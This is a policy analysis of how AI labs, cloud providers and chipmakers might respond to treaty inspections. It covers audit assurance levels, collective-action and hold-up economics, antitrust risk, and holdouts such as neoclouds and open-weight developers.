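It is too early to tell how the companies will behave when inspectors arrive. By the end of 2025, the regulators had set up their examination teams and drafted plans for 2026, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). No on-site inspection appears to have become public by early December 2026, but one could have taken place without being made public, since the regulators do not normally publish their recommendations.

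OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the 19 suppliers, but officials said at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining but did not name them, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). There is no timetable.

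Any supplier not on the list can apply for designation by paying a fixed fee, and the regulators then take six months to assess it. A frontier lab that applied would be asking foreign officials for compulsory inspection, which no lab has done yet. Its motive would probably be commercial, because banks might prefer a supplier that their own regulators oversee. Andries also has an interest in presenting his system as popular, so his remark is weak evidence until a lab applies.

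Even a lab under DORA would not have to show inspectors its most sensitive work. The inspectors check whether a failure could harm financial firms. They might ask what happens to a bank when the lab withdraws an old model, or who could steal the bank's data, but they would have little reason to ask about an unreleased model that no bank uses. At a large cloud provider, they could inspect the machines that run a bank's accounts and ignore a large training run in the next hall.

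### Laws that apply to the labs themselves

The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering what inspectors would check under an AI treaty. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and, if these are not enough to judge compliance, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate large-scale risks. The developer may have to provide access through its normal interface or other technical means, including the source code. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can restrict a model or order the developer to withdraw it from the European market.

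To sell in Europe, American labs have accepted that foreign officials may ask for their source code under the EU AI Act. This supports the view that companies will tolerate a good deal of access to keep a large market. But the Act's rules on general-purpose models do not provide for routine visits or let officials enter a lab's offices or a data center. An evaluation under the Act is more like an investigation opened when the paperwork leaves doubts.

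The Commission also has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers show that they comply. Its safety chapter generally expects developers of the most capable models to use independent outside evaluators. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code went further than the Act. When Amodei called for outside evaluators a year later, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what he wanted was already law in Europe.

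American states have been slower to require audits. A California bill, SB 1047, would have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The companies objected to much more than the audits, so their opposition is weak evidence of how they felt about auditors. California's legislators dropped an audit requirement from the narrower law they passed in 2025.

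A law signed in July 2026 made Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike the audits promised under the White House accord, these will be required by law, so a company cannot drop them when the politics change. They will still be domestic checks, however. Illinois has no reason to share the results with Beijing, which would have no way of knowing how strict the auditors had been.

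### How much an auditor has to take on trust

Audits differ greatly in how hard it would be for a dishonest company to pass. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this:

- AAL-1: The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge a particular system. This was the best that existing audits achieved in January 2026.
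- AAL-2: The auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company. The proposal recommends this as the next goal for the leading labs.
- AAL-3: The auditor takes still less for granted. This was not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4: The auditor can rule out any deception serious enough to matter. This was not feasible either.

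Most outside assessments had less access than even the first level, because they relied on public information and publicly available products. When labs did give assessors access to private material, they usually did so under individual contracts whose terms were rarely public. A lab could strongly influence when the assessment took place, what it covered and what the assessor published.

Several contributors to the proposal work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain business if audits became common. But these contributors had little commercial reason to rank existing practice so low. Embedded evaluators have since gained deeper access at Anthropic, so some of their work is probably close to AAL-2.

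A treaty between rivals would need something much closer to AAL-4. Customers who buy a service after reading a SOC 2 report assume that the provider basically wants to keep their data safe. American and Chinese officials would not make that assumption about each other's labs. Inspectors would have to consider that a lab might keep a second set of records, or that its government might be helping it to cheat.

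The requirement is easier to meet if a treaty covers only one narrow question, such as how many chips a data center holds. Inspectors can compare their count with chipmakers' sales records and the site's power use, and they don't need to judge the company's whole safety culture. Negotiators could therefore start with data centers while auditors learn to check labs more reliably.

Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit to supervise the auditors, under standards that the government approves. Their model is the PCAOB, the American board that eventually gained access to Chinese companies' auditors. A treaty could copy this arrangement by having private auditors examine a lab and international inspectors examine the auditors' files and repeat some of their tests. The lab would have fewer foreign visitors, but the auditors' files would contain many of its secrets, and each government would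 have to trust the other's auditors to be honest. The proposal recommends rules against choosing lenient auditors and waiting periods before auditors can take jobs at labs, both of which would help governments trust the auditors.

### What cloud audits would need to add

Security auditors check who can get into a system, but usually not what customers compute with it. A cloud provider could pass every audit in the table while renting out chips for a training run that a treaty had banned. Some controls that auditors praise would make an inspector's job harder. If a provider encrypts customers' work so that its own staff cannot read it, the staff cannot tell an inspector what that work is.

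Billing records would be a better starting point. Cloud providers record how many hours each customer uses each type of chip because they charge for that use, and financial auditors already test whether reported revenue matches such records. An inspector could add up the hours to find customers that use enough chips for a large training run. But a company that trains models on its own chips, as Google does, may have no billing records for them. An inspector would need to check its internal records of chip use separately, and the company would have more opportunity to alter them.

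### When a rival government wants to look

Technology companies have occasionally let rival states examine their most sensitive products. In 2003 Microsoft agreed to let the Chinese government view Windows source code, and in 2016 it opened a centre in Beijing for such reviews. IBM confirmed in 2015 that it let some governments look at code in a secure room from which they could not take copies. Both companies wanted to sell to customers who feared that American software contained backdoors.

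These reviews are a better precedent for inspecting a lab than any security certificate, because the companies showed valuable secrets to officials they had good reason to distrust. The precedent is still imperfect, because Windows has tens of millions of lines of code, of which a reader can remember little, while an AI training method may fit in a sentence. Microsoft and IBM also controlled the review room and could end the arrangement.

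Their own government may also object. In 2017 Reuters reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had let a Russian company review the code of ArcSight, a program the Pentagon used to detect cyberattacks. The review was a condition of selling to Russian government customers. Congress responded the next year with a law requiring the Pentagon's technology suppliers to disclose such foreign reviews. A frontier lab that works for the American military would expect at least as much suspicion if it admitted Chinese inspectors without the US government's approval.

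Cloud companies have usually dealt with China by separating their business there from the rest. A Chinese company, 21Vianet, operates Microsoft's cloud in mainland China, and Amazon's cloud regions there also have Chinese operators. Chinese officials can inspect those data centers without getting access to the ones in Virginia or Ireland. This has let American companies stay in the market while giving up very little. They could not do the same under an AI treaty, because Chinese inspectors would need to see the sites the companies would most want to keep separate.

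## Whether a few dominant firms bargain differently from a fragmented industry

Amazon and Microsoft could each make their own arrangements for China, but a treaty would cover all the large cloud companies, labs and chipmakers, so they would have good reason to negotiate its terms together. Chemical companies did so through an association of nearly 200 members, whereas a handful of companies dominate AI. Economic theory gives reasons to expect a small group to agree more easily, but also to agree to less.

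### Why a small group may agree more easily

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups are better than large ones at providing benefits that all their members share. A company that will enjoy a benefit whether or not it helps pay for it would rather leave the cost to others, and in a large group nobody notices one missing contribution. A member of a small group may gain so much that it will pay the whole cost itself.

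Public trust in an industry can be a shared benefit of this sort. Suppose inspection would restore trust worth 100 to an industry, which firms share in proportion to their sales, and would cost each inspected firm 15. A firm with a fifth of the market would gain 20 and accept, even if no other firm did, while one of fifty equal firms would gain only 2 and refuse.

This version assumes that a single inspected firm restores trust in the whole industry, and that a small firm pays as much for inspection as a large one. In the table, trust instead returns gradually as more firms accept inspection, and each of the fifty small firms pays only 1.5.

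| | Five equal firms | Fifty equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of inspection to each firm | 15 | 1.5 |
| Net result for a firm that accepts alone | Loss of 11 | Loss of 1.46 |
| Net result for each firm if all accept | Gain of 5 | Gain of 0.5 |
| Result for a firm that stays out while the rest accept | Gain of 16 | Gain of 1.96 |
| What each of the others loses when one firm stays out | 4 | 0.04 |

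Now even a firm with a fifth of the market would not accept inspection first, because it would restore trust worth 20 and keep only 4 of it. All five would be better off if they all accepted, but each would do best if the other four accepted and it did not. They can solve this by agreeing that nobody will accept unless everybody does. Five chief executives can easily negotiate such a deal and see who breaks it, but fifty would find this much harder.

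### Why a small group may agree to less

A deal that requires every firm to sign gives each one a veto. Suppose four firms in an industry of five will accept inspection only if the fifth does too. Each of the four expects to gain 5, so the fifth can demand concessions worth up to 20 before it signs, such as a rule that keeps inspectors out of its research offices. Economists call this hold-up. One of fifty small firms has much less power, because the other 49 would lose only 0.04 each by going ahead without it. But if 13 stayed out, the remaining 37 would lose money by continuing.

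Olson recognised the problem too, pointing out that companies that agree to raise prices need almost everyone to join, because a company outside the deal can take their customers. The last one to join can therefore demand a large part of the profit. When companies lobby for a law that helps all of them, they welcome new members but don't need every company to join.

Inspection could resemble either case. If its main purpose is to improve the industry's reputation, most firms can go ahead without a reluctant one. If inspectors verify a limit on AI development, a lab that hasn't accepted the limit could overtake the others, so the other labs would probably refuse to slow down until it joined.

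A dominant firm can also have leverage over a government that depends on it. Officials would struggle to write inspection rules for frontier labs without help from people who work in them, and they may be unwilling to punish a company whose products they use. Microsoft remained one of the US government's main suppliers after Chinese hackers read officials' email on its service. But the companies also depend on governments. Anthropic thought the Commerce Department was wrong to suspend foreign access to its models in June 2026, but complied the same day. A company has more bargaining power while officials are drafting a law and want its help than after the law is in force.

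The table shows the assumptions that decide between Olson's case for small groups and the hold-up argument.

| | A few firms agree easily if | A few firms weaken the deal if |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of inspection | It restores the industry's reputation | It verifies a limit on development |
| A firm that stays out | The others can go ahead without it | The others will not move until it joins |
| The firms' interests | They want similar terms | They want inspectors to look at somebody else |
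| Relations with government | The firms need its permission more than it needs them | It needs their products or expertise more |

Neither argument applies if the public judges each company separately. A careful lab would then keep most of the trust it earned, and could decide whether to accept inspection without worrying about how many rivals it had.

### How concentrated each layer is

In the 1990s the Chemical Manufacturers Association represented 193 companies with more than 90 per cent of American capacity to make basic chemicals, according to a White House fact sheet hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The AI industry is much more concentrated, though how much varies by layer.

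| Layer | Leading companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US basic chemicals, 1990s | 193 CMA members | Over 90 per cent together, or about 0.5 per cent each on average |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | Roughly 80 to 90 per cent of sales, a common estimate for 2025 |
| Chip manufacture, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC; Samsung; SMIC | 72.5 per cent; 5.9 per cent; 5.4 per cent |
| Cloud, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon; Microsoft; Google | 26 per cent; 19 per cent; 16 per cent |
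| Frontier models | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the United States | No comparable figure |

The manufacturing figures are TrendForce research reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). They cover all chips made to other companies' designs, and TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips is probably higher. The cloud figures, from Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026), include ordinary storage and computing as well as AI. Sales would be a poor guide for frontier models, because inspectors would care more about what a model can do than how many people pay for it.

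If one firm's inspection could restore trust worth 100 at a cost of 15, as in the first example above, a firm would need more than 15 per cent of the market to gain from accepting alone. TSMC and Nvidia are far above that level, and the three largest cloud companies are just above it. Oracle and Alibaba, with 4 per cent of the cloud market each, are well below it. The average CMA member is also well below it, yet the CMA supported inspection. But a few of its members are very large and could gain much more than the rest.

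An inspection regime would probably need TSMC's cooperation more than any other company's. Inspectors could not reliably check the number of advanced chips in the world without its production records, and neither Samsung nor China's SMIC could soon replace its factories. But Taiwan's diplomatic status may be a bigger obstacle than TSMC itself, because Taiwan does not belong to the United Nations or the CWC, and China would object to a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. Negotiators could perhaps copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement that includes the United States.

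Cloud companies may find it harder to agree because their positions are changing quickly. Google's market share rose from 13 to 16 per cent in a year, while Amazon's fell from 29 to 26 per cent. Total spending grew by 55 per cent. SpaceX, with 3 per cent, and Anthropic, with 2 per cent, entered the top ten for the first time. A company that is catching up has more to lose from a limit on new data centers than one that has already built its own.

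Many of these companies also supply one another. Google owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power, but the two compete in frontier models and now, on a small scale, in cloud services. Microsoft supplies OpenAI with computing power and competes with it for business customers. Nvidia sells chips to Google and Amazon, which design their own chips to reduce their dependence on Nvidia.

These ties could spread inspection through the industry. If a cloud provider agreed to let inspectors examine its machines, the labs that rented them would have to accept inspection or switch providers. The ties also give companies reasons to want different treaties, so five or six companies can easily have as many incompatible demands. A lab would prefer inspectors to count chips in somebody else's data center, while a cloud provider might prefer them to question the lab. Nvidia would lose sales under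 a limit on chips, but hardly any under a rule about how labs test their models.

### What a trade association can do

The CMA gave chemical companies a common position and paid for work that few would have done alone. As an invented example, if helping to draft a treaty took $2 million of experts' time, split equally among 193 members, each would pay about $10,000. The association's experts had helped to draft the inspection procedures and its members had tried them out, so it could tell critics of the treaty that "we helped write the provisions".

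The CMA also avoided the difficulty of negotiating with 193 companies, because executives from ten large ones dealt with the government. Olson would have expected this, since he cited a study of a large bank in which committees that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. So the chemical industry may have bargained much as a concentrated industry would, with the smaller companies following the large ones.

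Small companies could join the large ones in supporting the treaty because it required most of them only to report a rough range of production. The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 260 or more members were typically small businesses, also supported ratification. If the treaty had required every small plant to host inspectors regularly, small companies might well have opposed it.

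ICCA, the world chemical association, says its industry saw itself during the treaty negotiations as a partner of governments as well as a subject of inspection. The industry kept working with the OPCW, which carries out the inspections, after the treaty took effect. ICCA and the OPCW have a joint steering committee, and in 2015 they set up a working group under that committee.

The closest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members discuss safety practices and fund research, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum could probably draft inspection procedures, since its members include leading labs and the three largest cloud companies. It could also organise a trial inspection at a working data center, with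 each member sending an engineer to act as an inspector. The host might not want to show the site to its competitors, though.

The Forum would find it harder to speak for the whole industry. Its members in 2025 did not include Nvidia, xAI or any Chinese company, whereas the chemical associations that met in Canberra in 1989 represented nearly the whole world industry. A similarly representative AI meeting would need to include the Chinese industry alliance that collected safety commitments from 17 companies in 2024. When the Forum began, an OpenAI spokesperson said the Forum would not lobby governments, and lobbying was a large part of the CMA's work.

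### What competition law allows

American companies take a legal risk when they coordinate with competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against their harms, but they condemn some, such as deals between competitors to fix prices or limit output, without considering the companies' reasons. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a joint pause in AI development could count as a limit on output.

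Safety might not be a defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs because the possible harm from AI is much greater, but labs would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

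Inspection can add to the legal risk of a private pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs then stop work on similar models. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement. If the labs sign a formal agreement, the terms that make it effective, such as checks and penalties for cheating, are also evidence against them in court. The labs could instead sign separate contracts with the same auditor, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work.

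An agreement among companies to admit inspectors should carry less antitrust risk than an agreement to slow development. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, told the US antitrust agencies that the main question is whether a collaboration is likely to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude competitors or suppress innovation. Companies could jointly test inspection procedures without doing any of these things, as long as they did not exchange prices or release plans.

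They may also lobby together. In a 1961 case about railroads that had campaigned against the trucking industry, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not prohibit companies from jointly asking for laws, even laws that hurt their competitors. The table gives rough judgements of the risk in the United States.

| What the companies do together | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Campaign for an inspection treaty | Very low |
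| Draft procedures and hold trial inspections | Low, if they do not share business plans |
| Privately agree to slow down, with inspectors to check | High |
| Obey a law that requires a slowdown and inspection | Very low |

Competition law therefore gives labs that want a verified slowdown a reason to prefer a treaty to a private deal. Felstead similarly argues that companies do not conspire by obeying a national law.

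The labs have already faced the kind of litigation Felstead describes. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* that the plaintiffs argue executives agreed to a slowdown when they publicly welcomed the essay, and that customers would get less for their money. The claim looks weak, because an executive can praise an idea without agreeing to do anything. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation.

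Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one before starting work. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

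Labs may not need a full antitrust exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts on an antitrust panel opposed one, but many wanted the antitrust agencies to publish guidance or quickly answer companies' questions about specific plans. One expert suggested a standard-setting organisation, a role the Frontier Model Forum might fill. Another warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. The agencies are already revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

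Lawyers disagree about how much the present uncertainty over antitrust law matters. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. Guidance should cover trial inspections, because officials could approve them without approving a slowdown.

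### How quickly six companies agreed in September

The White House accord of September 2026 shows that a few AI executives can agree quickly. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’* that Zuckerberg had the idea only the week before the executives agreed to it. Two people familiar with the talks told Politico that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Governments took more than two decades to get from the first chemical weapons talks in Geneva to a finished treaty. They had far more to settle, but an association of 193 companies could not have approved even a one-page text in a week.

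The speed fits Olson's argument, and the lack of penalties fits the hold-up argument. Zuckerberg said he wanted an accord "that the whole industry could come to", which suggests he chose terms few companies would refuse. But the accord went ahead without Microsoft's or Amazon's signature, so neither company had a veto. Trump's dislike of regulation could also explain the weak terms, even if no company demanded them.

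The companies also gave up little by agreeing to the accord. Several already worked with outside evaluators, and a company that disliked its auditor's findings would face no fine. If a full inspection costs a large firm 15, as in the examples above, the accord probably cost closer to 1. It is therefore weak evidence of what the six would do if inspectors from a rival country wanted to enter their labs. Early drafts would be better evidence, because they would show whether the text ever contained penalties and who asked to remove them.

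## Smaller clouds, smaller labs and open-weight developers as holdouts

None of the six companies that signed the White House accord is a neocloud or a small lab. An inspection treaty might need some of these smaller companies to take part too. A developer that wanted to avoid inspectors could rent chips from a small cloud provider, and a lab a few months behind the leaders could overtake them if the leaders alone slowed down.

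A holdout is a firm that stays outside an inspection regime or refuses to cooperate with it. If its country had joined the treaty, the firm could stay out only by moving abroad, hiding its work, or having persuaded the negotiators to exempt it.

### What a neocloud would gain by staying out

CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, is growing fast and deeply in debt. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, reports that the company's revenue rose 168 per cent in a year to $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It owed about $46.9 billion, and its operating income of $207 million covered only a quarter of its interest costs. It had also signed contracts for $132.5 billion in future revenue.

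Inspection visits would be a tiny expense for a company of CoreWeave's size. A two-day chip count at a site with 100,000 chips might cost $240,000, less than CoreWeave pays in interest every 40 minutes.

A neocloud could gain much more by charging for secrecy. If customers paid a hypothetical extra 10 cents an hour per chip to keep inspectors out, a fully rented data center with 100,000 chips would earn an extra $88 million a year. Most customers would have no reason to pay the premium, but a lab planning a forbidden training run would.

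CoreWeave would probably worry more about a limit on training than about the inspectors who enforced it. If labs needed fewer chips, some might try to get out of their contracts, and CoreWeave would still owe its lenders.

A single neocloud that stayed out of the inspection system could defeat a strict limit. With a thousand H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it would take about 29 days to pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose. A neocloud that small would matter much less under Baker and colleagues' higher threshold.

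### Whether suppliers, lenders or customers could insist on inspection

Neoclouds depend heavily on Nvidia. CoreWeave (2026) said in its first-quarter filing that all its AI chips were Nvidia's, because its customers' contracts required them. It had no long-term agreement that guaranteed supply.

Nvidia also helps to finance these companies. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* calls it "something of a central bank". The total of more than $170 billion includes up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang*, but it also covers other large customers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) puts guarantees alone at up to $118 billion, including up to $105 billion related to data centers for OpenAI.

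Nvidia already attaches conditions to its loan guarantees. *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment at a campus in Ohio in return for a guarantee. Nvidia could likewise ask a neocloud to admit inspectors. But the Ohio condition increased Nvidia's sales, while an inspection clause might send customers to other chipmakers. Nvidia would probably add one only if governments banned sales to uninspected sites. Even then, a neocloud could keep using its existing chips for years.

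Lenders have a lot of influence too. CoreWeave's loans restrict further borrowing, mergers and sales of assets, and one $8.5 billion loan also requires it to protect itself against changes in interest rates and power costs. A lender could also require borrowers to admit inspectors. It would want to do so if an uninspected data center risked losing its chip supply or its customers, since either could stop the borrower from repaying.

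Neoclouds are currently in a weak position to refuse such terms. In October 2026 the Australian neocloud Firmus dropped a share sale of up to $5.5 billion after struggling to attract investors, and Nvidia was reportedly discussing investing in it.

A few large customers could also insist on inspection. Sean's *Customer Concentration, Explained* (2026) reports that in the third quarter, CoreWeave's two biggest customers provided 30 and 24 per cent of its revenue, and the biggest customer of Nebius, another neocloud, provided 33 per cent. The companies' filings do not name these customers. Customers are also becoming lenders by paying in advance. Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) reports that CoreWeave received $2.1 billion this way that quarter and expected about $9 billion more within three months.

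A lab that had to show inspectors where it trained its models would rent only from inspected neoclouds, and a neocloud that depended on two or three such labs would have to accept inspection. But a lab that wanted to avoid inspectors would look for an uninspected neocloud. Pressure from customers could therefore bring most of the industry into the regime and still leave out the few providers that inspectors most needed to visit.

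Small cloud companies might not have to host inspectors themselves. Many of them, like the larger CoreWeave, rent space in other companies' data centers, and the landlord could admit one team to count several tenants' chips. This would make the plan from Scher and colleagues easier to accept, because the owner of 17 H100s could move them into a shared building that inspectors already monitored.

### Labs far from the frontier and labs close behind it

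Most AI developers are far from the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language. A treaty on frontier AI would not need to cover a developer like that. Such a developer would lose nothing by supporting the treaty and could do little harm by staying out.

Labs just behind the leaders are a much bigger problem. They include the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), by August 2026 their models could do many of the coding tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. These labs have a large market to win, and inspectors might learn how they train good models with fewer chips than the leaders have.

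Several studies have measured how far behind these labs are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched the scores of the best open-weight models. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that open and closed models could complete. Barry, writing for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared the two kinds of model on hacking and related skills.

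| Measure | Open-weight models | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 93 days |
| General index, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo, the best American model | 177 days |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 (Mozilla) | Open models in general | About 4.4 months |
| Cyber skills, autumn 2026 (Barry) | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

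Open-weight models fall further behind the leading labs' models between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The true lag is probably longer than Raschka's figures, because leading labs have stronger unreleased models. The lag in cyber skills, which matters most for a treaty meant to prevent attacks, is longer than the general lag.

A near-frontier lab outside the regime could quickly defeat a limit on development. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They expected developers in the next closest country to catch up, probably in a couple of years, if the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the limit elsewhere. Overtaking would be harder than catching up, because the followers would no longer have a leader to learn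 from.

The same lab might support a treaty that set a fixed ceiling above its own position, because the leaders would have to stop at the ceiling while the lab caught up, and inspectors would assure it that they had stopped. It would have much more reason to oppose a treaty that froze every company where it was. Negotiators could therefore win over some near-frontier labs by setting such a ceiling, although this would make the leaders less willing to sign.

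### What inspectors could check before and after an open release

Before an open-weight developer publishes a model, inspectors can count the developer's chips, read its training logs and ask for its safety tests, much as they would at any other lab. Once the weights are public, anyone can download them, retrain the model to remove its safeguards and run it without telling the developer.

Inspectors would have no realistic chance of finding the copies of an open-weight model. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. The plan from Scher and colleagues would let a group of chips that small stay outside monitored facilities. Mozilla reports that the best model able to run on a single server scores only ten points below the top model on a widely used index.

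California's legislators faced the same problem with SB 1047, which was vetoed. The final bill required developers to be able to shut down their models, but exempted copies outside their control. An AI treaty would have to check models before they are published. If a developer outside the treaty published a dangerous model even once, people in every member country could get it.

Open-weight developers still keep some secrets. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. But these developers seem to worry more about a ban on publishing than about what inspectors would see.

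### What open-weight developers have said

In July 2026, while Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies published a letter defending open weights. They warned that restrictions could drive more users to Chinese AI (Chow, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, 2026). None of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model (James, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, 2026). OpenAI signed later (TechRadar, *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*), and Anthropic also opposed blanket bans (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). By September Washington had decided against a ban.

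A company could sign the letter and still accept inspection. Two months later, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI promised to hire auditors. The French developer Mistral, which publishes many of its models' weights, signed the European Union's code of practice in 2025, including the chapter on outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign the code, and had opposed SB 1047 partly because it thought the bill would expose open-source developers to too much legal risk.

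The main Chinese developers have promised to test their own models, but none appears to have publicly endorsed licences, foreign audits or a limit on computing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money. A worldwide limit on computing might suit a lab that is short of chips, because it would hold back American rivals more. A chip count might suit it less, since inspectors could find chips smuggled in despite American export controls.

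### How small chemical companies came to accept the treaty

Small firms could have opposed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Senators had claimed in debate that the National Federation of Independent Business, the main American lobby for small firms, was against the treaty. Its vice president, Dan Danner, told the Wall Street Journal that this was "100% incorrect", in a quotation published by the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention. He added: "It is now our belief our members are not going to be impacted."

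Danner was denying that the federation opposed the treaty rather than announcing a change of position, although "now" suggests that it had been less sure before. He did not say that the federation supported ratification. The association of small specialty manufacturers said that it supported ratification, even though some of its members would have to file declarations.

The treaty's thresholds helped reassure both groups. Companies that had to report only a range of output did not have to name the chemicals they made, according to the working group's fact sheet on the Federation of American Scientists' website. Companies that only used these chemicals had no duties.

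An exemption might also persuade AI companies that neither train large models nor depend on them to accept inspection. It would work less well for the many start-ups that build products on other companies' open models. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, yet the start-up investor Y Combinator and many small companies opposed it. Some feared that Meta would stop publishing its models. The chemical treaty did not threaten small firms' supplies of ordinary chemicals, so those firms had no similar reason to defend the large producers.

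A low threshold would also create opponents among developers not usually considered frontier labs. Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. The larger version of the model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Training it took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is six times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

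### When the threshold has to fall

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing power. Estimates for language models up to 2023 suggested that the amount needed halved about every eight months, and it may now be falling faster. Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at their proposed limit will become more capable over time, perhaps much more.

The table shows what this could mean for a dangerous ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today. It gives the number of H100s a developer would need to finish the training run in 90 days.

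| | Computing needed halves every 8 months | Computing needed halves every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 32,000 chips | 32,000 chips |
| In two years | 4,000 chips | 500 chips |
| In four years | 500 chips | 8 chips |

At the slower rate, a threshold of several thousand chips would cover this run for about two years. After that, a small neocloud could host it without inspection. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the run's cost would fall from about $170 million today to less than $3 million in four years.

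Negotiators could lower the threshold as methods improved, but each cut would bring in companies that had accepted the treaty because it exempted them. Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention widened in a similar way. The convention delayed routine inspections of plants making unlisted organic chemicals until its fourth year, but by 2025 these were the only industrial sites that inspectors visited in Britain. Chemical companies tolerated this because the visits were rare and short. AI companies that expected permanent inspectors would be more likely to fight a treaty from the start.

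Scher and colleagues would also slow the fall by restricting research into better training methods. This would weaken the exemption in another way, because a small lab can do such research with few chips. The lab could stay far below the computing threshold and still have to answer inspectors' questions.

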